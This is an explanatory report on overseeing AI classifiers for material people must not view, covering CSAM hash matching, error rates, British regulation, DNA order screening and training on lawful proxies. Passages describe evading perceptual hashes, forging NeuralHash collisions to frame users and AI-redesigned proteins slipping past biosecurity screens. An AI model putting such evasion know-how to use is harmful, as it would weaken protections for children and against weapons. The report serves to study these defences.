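# Supervising AI judgments on material that human overseers must not view

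## Why some AI judgments cannot be checked by looking

Companies and governments use AI systems to decide whether an image shows the sexual abuse of a child, and whether a conversation with a chatbot reveals dangerous knowledge about biology or weapons. People usually check an automated decision by looking at the same content and seeing whether they agree, but most overseers cannot do that here. Possessing the content may be a crime, seeing it may harm the viewer, or reading it may spread dangerous knowledge. *Restricted material* is content that most overseers must not view for at least one of these reasons. The kind with the longest public record is child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

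Suppose someone uploads a photograph to an online storage service. A *classifier*, a model that sorts content into categories such as permitted and prohibited, computes a score for the photograph. The score passes the company's threshold, so the service blocks the file and suspends the account. The only way to tell whether the photograph shows abuse is to look at it. If it does, a child may need help, and in the United States the company must report it. If it is an ordinary family photograph, an innocent person has lost an account and may have to explain themselves to the police.

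### Where a person normally looks

Someone has to view the material to label the training examples, long before a classifier checks an upload. A *label* is the answer that developers treat as correct for one item, and the classifier learns from thousands or millions of them. In the United States, much of this work is done by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, the national clearing house for reports of child exploitation. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files that year, recording the type of content and the children's estimated age range. NCMEC also helped OpenAI train and evaluate the image classifier it released in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

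A person's label can differ a good deal from what a company's systems record. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff marked more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies marked just over 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Some of that gap may come from companies not ticking the box on the form, so it does not measure how well their software recognises such images. But training a classifier on the companies' markings would have taught it that most of these files were not AI-generated.

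People next have reason to look at the material when they test the finished classifier. Developers run it on labelled items that they kept out of training and count how often its answer matches the label. They may then test it again on live traffic, which reviewers must label afterwards. OpenAI's (2026) model card for its classifier treats these offline and online evaluations separately.

Once the system is running, people review single decisions. Amazon's photo storage service compares uploads with a list of confirmed abuse images, and human reviewers verify each match. In 2025 the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts, according to Amazon. Makers of free detection tools require a similar step from their users. An organisation that wants OpenAI's classifier must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, as ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and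 a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains. (ROOST makes free safety software, including a tool for this kind of review.)

The last check is a *sampling audit*, in which authorised viewers examine a random selection of the system's decisions over time to estimate its error rates. The sample has to include items that the system let through, which no reviewer would otherwise open. An audit is also the only way to notice that the uploads have changed since the system was tested, for instance because a new image generator has come into use.

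Removing the person from one of these steps tends to mean that someone has to look at the material at another point. British border officers can now scan a traveller's phone for abuse images in about 15 seconds. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the officer gets an alert and never sees the content. This works because police have already examined every image in the database the scan uses. The scan will not detect new material that is not yet in the database, according to the same factsheet.

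### Three reasons for not looking

The simplest bar is legal. In most countries possessing CSAM is an offence, and wanting to test software is seldom an excuse, so an engineer cannot keep it for that purpose. But a legislature can exempt particular people or bodies, and the number of images they view then makes no legal difference. An *authorised viewer* is a person whom law or clearance permits to see restricted material.

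Legal permission to view material does not protect people from trauma, which grows with exposure. Employers can reduce each person's exposure without any change in the law. Once an NCMEC analyst has labelled a file, for example, NCMEC recognises later copies automatically, so staff need not view the same abuse again. This avoids a large amount of repeat viewing because images circulate for decades. One child's abuse imagery has appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over 20 years.

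Hazardous knowledge is different again because the danger grows with the number of people who learn it, so as few people as possible should read it. If a chatbot gives an answer that would really help someone make a weapon, a specialist who already knows the method learns nothing by checking it, and could check a thousand similar answers without adding to the danger. A reviewer who didn't know the method becomes one more person who could use it, repeat it or have it stolen from their notes, and nobody can make them forget it. A written test set is also hazardous, because it gathers dangerous answers in one file and marks which of them are correct.

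These differences matter because a remedy for one harm can worsen another. Rotating staff reduces each person's exposure to abuse images, but for weapons material it increases the number of people who learn dangerous information. Having a single specialist read everything would limit the spread of weapons knowledge, but it would be cruel to make one person view all the CSAM. Authorisation resolves the legal problem in either case, but it doesn't reduce the psychological harm to reviewers or the risk from people learning about weapons.

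When AI researchers worry about supervision, they usually have in mind *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for the people themselves. For example, an overseer might read every line of a computer program and still be unable to tell whether it is safe. The problem here is different because the overseer could judge the material but is not allowed to look at it. A trained analyst who opened the uploaded photograph could usually say what it was. Even trained analysts are not perfectly reliable, and NCMEC has them review a file at least three times before it shares the file's code with companies.

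So a right answer exists and some people can supply it, which is not always true in scalable oversight. But one common scalable oversight technique, having a second AI system point the human to the decisive evidence, is little help if the human must not see that evidence. The two problems can also occur together. For example, judging whether a long technical conversation gives real help to a weapon maker takes expertise as well as clearance, and few people have both.

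### Measuring the errors

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless item that it flags, and a *miss* is a prohibited item that it lets through. How much these errors matter depends on the *base rate*, the proportion of prohibited items among all the items the classifier checks. The invented figures below describe one million uploads with a base rate of one in a thousand.

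| | Prohibited | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,890 |
| Let through | 100 (misses) | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Recall* is the share of prohibited items that the system flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are prohibited, here 900 of 10,890, or about 8%. Although the system wrongly flags only 1% of harmless images, it produces about eleven false alarms for every abuse image it correctly flags.

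Plain accuracy does not show any of this. The classifier in the table classifies 99.0% of the uploads correctly, but a system that let everything through would be correct on 99.9% of them and find no abuse images. *Balanced accuracy* averages the accuracies on each class, so high accuracy on a common class cannot obscure failure on a rare one. The classifier gets 90% of prohibited items and 99% of harmless ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. The system that lets everything through gets 0% and 100% right, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

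Precision follows from the other quantities by a short formula, in which the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Developers often test on a set in which half the items are prohibited, because a set with only one prohibited item in a thousand would need to be very large. For the same classifier, the formula gives a precision of 98.9% at a base rate of 50%, but 0.9% at a base rate of one in ten thousand. Precision measured on a test set is therefore almost useless for predicting precision in live use until someone has estimated the base rate there.

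Amazon's scan of its AI training data is a real case at the far end of this scale. Before training its models, the company scanned billions of items from the public web for known abuse images. In 2025 it removed 1,098,047 items and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers then went through them, and Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the US Senate's judiciary committee in a letter that 4,376 were CSAM and 99.60% were false positives, a precision of about 0.4%. Yet if the scan covered billions of items, it wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless item in a thousand, a rate that would look excellent in most laboratory tests.

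Amazon had accepted false positives in advance. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes a statement that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold". A lower threshold raises recall and lowers precision. That is a sensible trade for cleaning training data, since wrongly discarding a web image does almost no harm. It makes much less sense for reports to a child protection agency, whose staff have to deal with them. Amazon used one set of flags for both purposes and later retracted 1,093,671 reports.

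These measures help in interpreting the published results for OpenAI's classifier. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive images. Finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags would raise precision by a factor of about 1.9, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of flagged images as about twice as likely to contain abuse. Reviewers at fal, a company that tried the classifier early, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags, which is a precision figure for only the most certain cases. Another early partner, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a recall figure for one narrow kind of content.

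Finding as many images as the old tool is a weaker result than it may appear, because the comparison leaves out whatever both tools missed. Reviewers can measure precision by opening only the files the system flagged. To measure recall, they also need to know how many it missed, and those are among the files it let through. In the table, 100 misses are among 989,110 such files. A reviewer who opened these files at random would go through nearly 10,000 harmless ones, many of them private, for each miss.

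### How much material there is

By NCMEC's count, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. About 170,000 came from the public, and companies sent the rest, along with 61.8 million files. Many of the files were repeats, and only 13.9 million of the 29.4 million images and 7.3 million of the 26.3 million videos were unique. That still leaves 21.2 million unique images and videos, well above the 14.6 million files that NCMEC's analysts labelled that year.

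An AI-related report is a tip, and EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) warns against reading it as one victim or one image. NCMEC received 4,700 reports with some link to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Its annual report gave 1.5 million for 2025, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon's scan of training data. NCMEC now puts the 2025 figure at more than 400,000, which is consistent with removing the reports Amazon retracted. About half of the remaining reports did not contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI.

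For a time, then, most of the apparent surge consisted of flags that nobody had checked. A researcher writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society rightly suspected that the early figures did not mean hundreds of thousands of AI-generated images, but after a Bloomberg investigation wrongly concluded that all of Amazon's reports had flagged known abuse material. Amazon's human review later put the true share at about one in 250.

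Figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that finds abuse imagery and has it taken down, are smaller but more reliable, because its analysts assess the material before they count it. According to the UK government, the IWF confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025, 7% more than the year before. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 in 2024, a figure implied by the percentage rise the government gives. The IWF has announced that it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the totals as 6,310 for those six months and 4,512 for 2025. These totals cover only still images (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми*, 2026). They also include only what analysts found and examined, so the true total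 is at least this high.

*Known material* is restricted material that an authorised person has already seen, confirmed and listed, and all other restricted material is *new material*. AI image generators affect supervision because they can produce unlimited new material, and no list will contain an image that has just been made. Overseers also cannot dismiss these images as victimless. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe offenders who use these tools to depict real children, including past victims of abuse, and warn that realistic fakes make it harder for police to work out which children are in danger now.

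People have proposed four ways to deal with this problem, and many organisations combine them. The narrowest lets machines act only on known material, which they recognise by its *perceptual hash*, a short code computed from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. The second trains and tests classifiers on *proxies*, lawful and harmless substitutes for the restricted material, and relies on the classifiers also working on the real material. The third lets a small group of authorised viewers label and audit the real material under strict conditions, because its supporters think somebody has to look at it. The fourth relies on machines alone, either using one model to judge another's decisions or examining a model's internals for signs of what it has recognised.

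## Matching against material already identified

In matching, an authorised viewer looks at an image once, confirms that it is illegal and adds a code for it to a list. Software then computes the same kind of code for every upload and checks whether it is on the list. The software only has to detect that somebody has already judged the same picture, so it doesn't need to work out what the picture shows.

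Matching works best where the same files keep coming back. In *Preventing Child Exploitation on Our Apps*, Davis (2021), Facebook's head of safety, reported that more than 90% of the content the company sent to NCMEC over two months was the same as, or visually similar to, content already reported. Copies of six videos made up more than half of it. These figures probably make matching look more effective than it is, because a company that searches mainly for known files will find few new ones. Repeats were a smaller share of what NCMEC received in 2025, at 53% of images and 72% of videos, but they still amounted to 34.5 million files that nobody needed to judge again.

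Matching benefits victims as well as reviewers. IWF's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Online* notes that each new upload can harm the person in the picture again. A platform can remove a match "without anyone having to see it first", according to DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), a press release from the British ministry responsible for online safety.

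Engineers can test matching without any restricted material. The software processes all pictures the same way, so they can use holiday photographs. They can make altered copies and count how many the software recognises, then compare millions of unrelated photographs and count the false matches. They can't test a classifier this way, because it has to recognise the illegal content itself.

Some people want automated judgment applied only to known material. In September 2024 Hungary, which then held the EU Council presidency, proposed restricting compulsory scanning to known CSAM because it considered the tools for detecting new material and grooming too unreliable. Britain's first code of practice on illegal content, from December 2024, had a similar limit. According to *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025), the code's only automated detection measures for services where users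 share content were matching images and web addresses against lists of known CSAM.

Smith, who writes about internet law, argues that software that sees little beyond the post itself lacks the context that can separate guilt from innocence. Smith also argues that a few false positives are enough to interfere disproportionately with free expression. Smith doesn't propose limiting the software to known material, and the point about context is also an objection to some lists of such material. An image of a child being abused is illegal almost wherever it appears, so a judgment about one copy applies to other copies. But footage of a terrorist attack may be propaganda in one post and news reporting in another, and an intimate photograph is lawful if the person in it agreed to share it. In those cases a match establishes only that the material is the same, and someone still has to consider the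 post.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

A *hash* is a short code that software computes from a file. An *exact hash*, such as SHA-256, depends on every bit of the file. Identical files always get the same code, and different files almost never do. But saving a photograph at a slightly lower quality changes its exact hash completely, so a list of exact hashes catches only perfect copies.

A perceptual hash tolerates small changes. The software counts the positions at which two codes differ, a number called the *Hamming distance*, and declares a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold. Here are two invented 16-bit hashes, one from a list and one from an upload:

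| | Hash |
|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1100 0101 |
| Upload | 1011 0110 1100 0001 |

They differ in two places, once in the second group of four and once in the last. With a threshold of three, the upload matches. Now suppose the service receives three more images. A heavily edited copy of the listed image differs from it in five bits, a harmless photograph with a similar layout differs in four, and an unrelated harmless photograph differs in eight. The choice of threshold determines which errors the service makes:

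| Threshold | Copies missed (of 2) | Harmless images flagged (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold gets all four images right, because one of the harmless photographs is closer to the listed image than the edited copy is.

Real hashes are longer, so they separate copies from unrelated pictures much better. PDQ, which Facebook made freely available in 2019, produces a hash of 256 bits. The software shrinks the image to a 64-by-64 grid of grey points and measures its broad patterns of light and dark. It keeps 256 of those measurements and writes a 1 for each one above the median and a 0 for the rest. In its documentation, Facebook recommends treating two images as a match if their hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer, about 12% of the total.

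PDQ's false matches come from different images with similar patterns of light and dark, such as two scanned pages of text or two faces in the same pose against a white wall. Their number therefore depends on what people upload. If PDQ's bits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated images would differ in 128 bits on average, and the chance of their differing in 31 or fewer would be below one in 10<sup>36</sup>. Checking a billion uploads against ten million listed hashes would then involve 10<sup>16</sup> comparisons and almost certainly produce no false matches.

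### Matching in practice

The British border scan is one of the simplest forms of matching. An officer who reasonably suspects that a traveller is carrying CSAM can now require them to unlock their phone, and software compares the phone's contents with the police's Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files. The officer sees only an alert, but someone else will probably have to look at the image later, because Border Force passes anyone it arrests to the police or the National Crime Agency for investigation.

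In trials, staff examined 44 devices with their owners' consent. According to the UK government, 70% of them produced useful intelligence, a third of which concerned child protection. Those yields are high, but the group of travellers was small and probably unusual, and the government gives no figure for false matches. About a fifth of the people asked refused. Under the new law, refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and officers can seize the phone and copy everything on it.

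In 2021, Apple planned to do something similar on a far larger scale. An iPhone would have computed a perceptual hash, called NeuralHash, for each photograph being uploaded to the company's online storage. Apple would have learned nothing about any single match until an account reached about 30 matches. It could then have decrypted low-resolution copies of the matching photographs, which its reviewers would have checked before reporting anyone.

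*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) reports that engineers compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. For safety, Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion a year. At the assumed rate, a person with 100,000 photographs has about a 10% chance of at least one false match, but the chance of 30 is practically nil.

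That calculation assumes the errors are independent. Someone who took 40 nearly identical photographs of one scene could get 40 false matches from a single coincidence, which is one reason Apple kept a human review at the end. The threshold also meant that an account with 29 abuse images would have gone unreported.

Critics objected more to what phones could be made to search for than to the system's accuracy. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2021) argued that a phone able to search for one list could search for any other, and that its owner could not know what was on the list. Researchers also extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software within weeks and produced pairs of different images with the same hash. Apple shelved the plan in 2022 (Martin 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

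Matching has since become a way to check the data that trains AI models. LAION-5B was a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, and developers had used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked it for abuse images that he could not lawfully open. Thiel picked out suspicious links using LAION's published scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe. Software sent those images to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service, which compared them with known material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts may view such images, then confirmed matches where it could.

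The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 of the links. It had identified these links from lists supplied by the IWF, the Canadian centre and Stanford, so its own staff never needed to look at the images.

Both numbers are minimums. Many of the links had stopped working by the time anyone checked them, and hashes could find only images already on a list. Thiel therefore also used a classifier and searched for images similar to those already found. These methods found material that was not on any list, and people at an authorised body had to view it to confirm it.

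Large AI companies now run such scans themselves. In 2025, Amazon's scans produced huge numbers of referrals that investigators could not use. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC called the company's reports "inactionable" because Amazon had not disclosed where the images came from, and nearly all of them turned out to be false positives. McNulty also said that other companies' AI-related reports contained information that police could act on, so news reports in early 2026 that described the 2025 scans as producing unusable referrals were not accurate for the practice in general.

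Amazon's false matches came from its threshold. If its scan covered two billion items, about one harmless item in 1,800 matched the list, while Apple had measured a rate of one in 33 million. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different software on different pictures. But the gap is large enough to show that a "hash match" establishes little on its own, and that an investigator also needs to know the threshold.

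### Screening DNA orders

A list of hashes is little use for checking a chatbot's answers, since a model can word the same dangerous fact in many different ways. Biology has a close counterpart to image matching at a later stage, when someone tries to make something physical from what they know. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised manufacturers, many of which compare each order with a list of *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic code from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If an order matches, a biologist reviews it and asks who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

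Most screening tools match on similarity rather than identity, so they require a choice of threshold, as perceptual hashes do. False positives occur because dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so a harmless order for one of those genes can resemble an entry on the list.

The list itself is a hazard, because it tells a reader which sequences experts worry about. Customers have secrets too, since an order can reveal a company's unpublished research. Baum, Berlips, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe SecureDNA, a free service that protects both. It works in four steps:

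1. The manufacturer's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each piece with a random number.
2. It sends the disguised pieces to several separate servers. Each server holds part of a secret key and applies its part without being able to read the pieces.
3. The manufacturer's computer removes the disguise. This leaves a code for each piece that nobody could have computed without the servers' help.
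4. A database holding codes for the sequences of concern, made with the same key, reports any matches.

The key is necessary because genetic sequences are easy to guess. If the database used an ordinary hash, a thief who stole it could compute the hash of every known virus and see which ones appeared. With a keyed hash, the thief can't do this without access to the key servers. The scheme can also match some altered copies, because its database includes predicted variants of the dangerous sequences as well as the originals.

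AI has made altered copies a more serious problem. Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, a group led from Microsoft, tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). Protein design software can propose a different sequence of building blocks for an existing protein, meant to keep its shape and function. The researchers used such software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the variants through four screening tools. The tools reliably recognised the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

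The group told the tools' developers and the relevant authorities in confidence, and spent months helping to improve the software before publishing. After the updates, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The study was done entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so the 3% that still got through may include few working toxins or many. The researchers placed the most sensitive details with a biosecurity organisation, IBBIS, which decides who may see them, so evidence about how well this screening works is now restricted too.

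### Where matching fails

The most serious gap is new material, which includes the cases where a child is most likely to be in danger now. A man who photographs his own abuse of a child and keeps the pictures on his phone would pass the border scan if the phone held nothing else. Defenders of matching reply that people who make new images often collect old ones too, and that once an authorised viewer confirms a new image, every service using the list can block it. That answer is good for an image that will circulate for decades, but much weaker for AI-generated images, since someone with a generator can keep making pictures faster than analysts can list them.

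Hash matching can miss altered copies of known images. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested several perceptual hashes against deliberate evasion. They could alter more than 99.9% of images so that the hash no longer matched but the picture looked much the same. A looser matching threshold would make this harder, but they estimated that one loose enough to help would flag more than a billion images a day on a large messaging service. This is a worst case, and Facebook's experience suggests that plenty of people share files without disguising them. The IWF accepts that no single technology is enough but argues that each barrier reduces circulation.

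Deliberate collisions matter more than chance ones. Researchers showed that a person could make an innocent picture match a chosen hash in Apple's NeuralHash system, which could be used to frame someone or overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Apple planned to run a second, secret hash on its own servers, since a picture altered to produce a false match on one hash is unlikely to do so on both. Human review is the other defence, but it requires someone to view the picture. American courts disagree about whether police may open a matched file without a warrant if nobody at the company has viewed it.

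An error in the list is worse than an error in a single comparison, because every service that uses the list repeats it. If an analyst lists a lawful picture by mistake, anyone who uploads it becomes a suspect. NCMEC hired the company Concentrix to re-examine more than half a million images and videos behind its list, and 99.99% of them met the American legal definition. Around 50 entries were wrong, which is a very good result. Trained analysts had compiled the list, with several reviews of each file.

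Other lists have no such review. The main database of intimate images lets people hash pictures on their own phones so that no stranger has to see them, but this means nobody can confirm that an entry is what the person says it is. Open Rights Group's *OFCOM FILE SCANNING* (2025), a briefing from the British digital rights organisation, warned that this creates a high risk of abuse, since anyone could submit a picture they wanted removed. The *Statement* (2026) of 18 May from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, nevertheless recommended that certain services match uploads against hashes of such images. The objection seems right, but fixing the problem by having a person check each entry would take away the privacy that persuades people to use the database.

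Outsiders can't inspect a list of abuse images, so they have to trust whoever compiles it. Apple's answer was to use only hashes that at least two child protection organisations in different countries had supplied. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) goes further, presenting cryptographic methods that let outside groups certify that they approved a list and let its operator prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it. Both methods make it harder to add political material secretly, though the certifying groups still have to include people who are allowed to view the images.

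Hashes can also reveal something about the original images. In *Inverting PhotoDNA*, Athalye (2021) trained a neural network to turn PhotoDNA hashes back into small, blurred pictures that sometimes resembled the originals. The results are too crude to replace the images, but they give reason to doubt that a hash list is harmless. Organisations therefore share their lists under contract, or keep them on a server that answers queries. DNA screeners have more reason to be strict, because a partly recovered sequence could still show a reader what to look for.

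### Ofcom's rules of November 2026

In Britain, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November recommends that certain services go beyond matching and use technology that can detect abuse images nobody has previously identified. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) includes a draft of a separate code for this, with "unknown content" in its title. Such codes describe measures that companies can take to meet their legal duties.

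The part on new material covers only large platforms and only what their users share publicly, according to Martin. In encrypted chats, where a platform can't read the messages, the platform may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom conceded that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". It also said that it has no power under the Act to regulate devices, so the rules do not revive anything like Apple's plan. A different part of the law lets Ofcom order a company to scan private messages with accredited software, but Ofcom had announced no accredited tool by mid-November.

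The same package will require more services, including pornography sites, to compare uploads with lists of known CSAM. Services will also have to use hashes to find terrorist content. Platforms must permanently ban adults they discover sharing CSAM, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report an image that somebody sent them. Without these exceptions, someone could get an enemy banned by sending them a known image.

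None of this is in force yet. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the minister responsible, Murray (2026), told Parliament that either House has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom may issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. According to Martin, they are expected to start in February 2027.

The IWF welcomed both the wider matching and the duty to look for new material, but others have objected. Baker (2026), posting on the Open Rights Group's social media server, warned that many small file-sharing services would have three options: install software to match terrorist content, block British users, or ignore fines until Ofcom asks a court to have the site blocked. He took the rule to cover all file-sharing platforms, whereas the 2025 proposal had covered small ones only if they were at high risk. Small services can manage the technology. In 2025 two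 file-sharing sites, 1Fichier and Gofile, adopted perceptual hashing for CSAM after Ofcom raised concerns about their compliance. But a service with few British users may not think it worth the trouble.

TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026* reported that other critics thought the proposals would set a dangerous precedent and do "little to protect children". Ofcom replied that it was not recommending the analysis of private communications. This partly answers the privacy concern but strengthens the doubt about effectiveness, because people who trade abuse images have good reason to do it in private.

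Smith objected on legal grounds to the 2025 proposals, which would have left platforms to find and configure suitable technology for several offences, including fraud and encouraging suicide. He doubted that users could predict which posts such a system would remove. Ofcom has since dropped the plan for fraud, saying it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect CSAM images, and will consult on other harms in spring 2027. Smith's point about missing context is also weakest for abuse images. His point about false positives still applies, and it applies more strongly to classifiers than to matching, because no person has previously judged the picture that a classifier flags. Services that follow the new code will need such classifiers, but very few developers may lawfully keep the images needed to train them.

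## Training on lawful substitutes

A developer who is not allowed to keep abuse images can still train a classifier on lawful pictures that share some features with them. The developer can use ordinary photographs to train software to estimate people's ages, and adult pornography to train it to recognise nudity. If an upload appears to show both a child and nudity, there is reason to suspect abuse.

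Training on lawful substitutes protects the researchers, who break no law and see nothing that could traumatise them. It also protects victims. Attackers have sometimes extracted training data from models, so a model trained on abuse images might expose something about the children in them. Training on holiday photographs and empty rooms avoids this risk. The makers can therefore publish the model and let outsiders look for its errors and biases, which is impossible with a classifier that a police force has to lock away. The British government forbids training models on its Child Abuse Image Database even when police do the work, as Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*.

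### From skin detectors to proxy tasks

The earliest tools looked for bare skin, and NuDetective, a Brazilian forensic program from 2010, did little else. In 2014 Sae-Bae and colleagues added a check for children's faces, using skin texture and the distances between facial features. Neural networks later made both kinds of detector more accurate. Macedo and colleagues, for example, combined Yahoo's free pornography detector with their own age estimator in 2018. But according to *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022), the aim hardly changed in a decade, and most developers were still building tools to detect children and nudity.

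Coelho and colleagues, a Brazilian group that includes a federal police officer, call this kind of substitute a *proxy task*. A proxy task needs public data for a sub-task related to recognising abuse images, such as estimating age, detecting nudity or classifying the room. It should also reproduce the restrictions of the real work. Police have few labelled examples and often have weak computers, they must keep contact between models and real images to a minimum, and their images differ from public ones. A model that needs a million labelled pictures is no use to a police unit with a few hundred, even if it does well on public data.

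In 2018, Vitorino and colleagues trained a network first on adult pornography and then on real police images. The lawful first stage improved the results, probably because it made the step from everyday photographs to police images less abrupt. But they could not distribute the finished model because it had been trained on the police images.

### A protocol in five steps

Coelho and colleagues recommend that researchers work in this order:

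1. Talk to police and read what is known about the material, to find out which features matter and which restrictions apply.
2. Define the proxy task exactly, with public datasets and fixed rules for training and scoring.
3. Run the best existing methods on it, to get a baseline.
4. Design a new method for the task and its restrictions.
5. Give the finished model to police, who run it on real images and report the scores.

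Researchers then use the scores in the first step of the next project. Coelho and colleagues had police run the experiments on real images only once, with their best model, to spare the officers further exposure. Coelho and colleagues also discourage stopping after the fourth step, which researchers without a police partner may be tempted to do.

The first step is hard because the researchers have to learn about images they will never see. Laranjeira and colleagues worked out a way to do this with RCPD, a test collection that Brazil's Federal Police helped to create in 2018. Of its 2,138 images, 836 are abuse images, 286 are adult pornography, and the rest are harmless. An officer used software on police computers to record features of each image, such as the number of people, the objects present, the type of place and the brightness. The researchers received only charts and totals for the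 whole collection. They decided not to release the numerical descriptions that neural networks compute from images, because someone might use them to generate similar material.

The charts showed that most of the children in RCPD are white. In Brazil, however, the most commonly reported victims of sexual abuse are black and brown girls aged 8 to 14. Forensic experts told the researchers that most of the material seized in Brazil appears to be foreign. A classifier could therefore do well on RCPD and still fail on pictures of the children most at risk in Brazil, where police use it.

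Remote analysis introduces its own errors. A check of the pictures showed that the software had wrongly labelled many of them as "ice floes" and "clean rooms". A police collection was unlikely to contain many pictures of ice floes, but a more plausible mistake might have gone unnoticed.

### Recognising a room from a few examples

In *Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Scene Classification in Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, Valois, Macedo and colleagues (2024) chose room classification as their sub-task for three reasons. Police analysts say that the surroundings help them judge ambiguous pictures, most abuse images are taken indoors, and rooms are easy to photograph lawfully. With police advice, the researchers selected about 408,000 public photographs of eight kinds of place, including bedrooms, bathrooms and classrooms, and named the collection Places8. The police had also asked for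 photographic studios, but the public source had none, so the researchers used television studios instead.

Coelho and colleagues used the same eight places but gave the model only five labelled examples of each, an approach called *few-shot classification*. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and has learned to give similar scenes similar numbers. The software averages the features of the examples in each class, then assigns a new image to the class whose average is most similar to the image's features.

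Real feature lists have hundreds of numbers. Suppose that there are only two, that each class has three examples, and that the new image has the features (6, 3):

| Class | Features of the examples | Average | Similarity to (6, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | (8, 1), (9, 3), (7, 2) | (8, 2) | 0.98 |
| Bedroom | (2, 7), (3, 9), (1, 8) | (2, 8) | 0.65 |

The similarity is the *cosine similarity*, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To calculate it, the software multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other, adds the results and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the bathroom, this gives (6 × 8 + 3 × 2) ÷ (√45 × √68) = 54 ÷ 55.3 ≈ 0.98. The software therefore classifies the new image as a bathroom.

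Training a network means adjusting its *weights*, the internal numbers that determine which features it computes. This network was trained only on public photographs, first a large collection of everyday pictures and then pictures of 268 kinds of place, none of which overlapped with the eight in the test. Police who want to use it supply a few examples of their own, and the software averages the features of those examples without changing any weights. One force can therefore pass the network to another with no risk that it contains traces of a victim. But the averages come from real images, so they have to stay with the force that computed them.

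### Results on real images

Coelho and colleagues report four main results, each averaged over 10,000 random draws of the examples. *Chance* is the expected score from picking answers at random.

| Test images | Source of the examples | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public photographs of eight places | Public photographs | 73.5% | 12.5% |
| 374 police images of six places | Police images | 63.4% | 16.7% |
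| The same 374 police images | Public photographs of eight places | 43.4% | 12.5% |
| RCPD, abuse or not | RCPD | 65.4% | 50% |

The first three scores measure only whether the software recognised the place, not whether it could recognise abuse. The 63.4% score is plain accuracy on classes of unequal size, so software that always named the most common room might score above 16.7%. The other three scores weight the classes equally.

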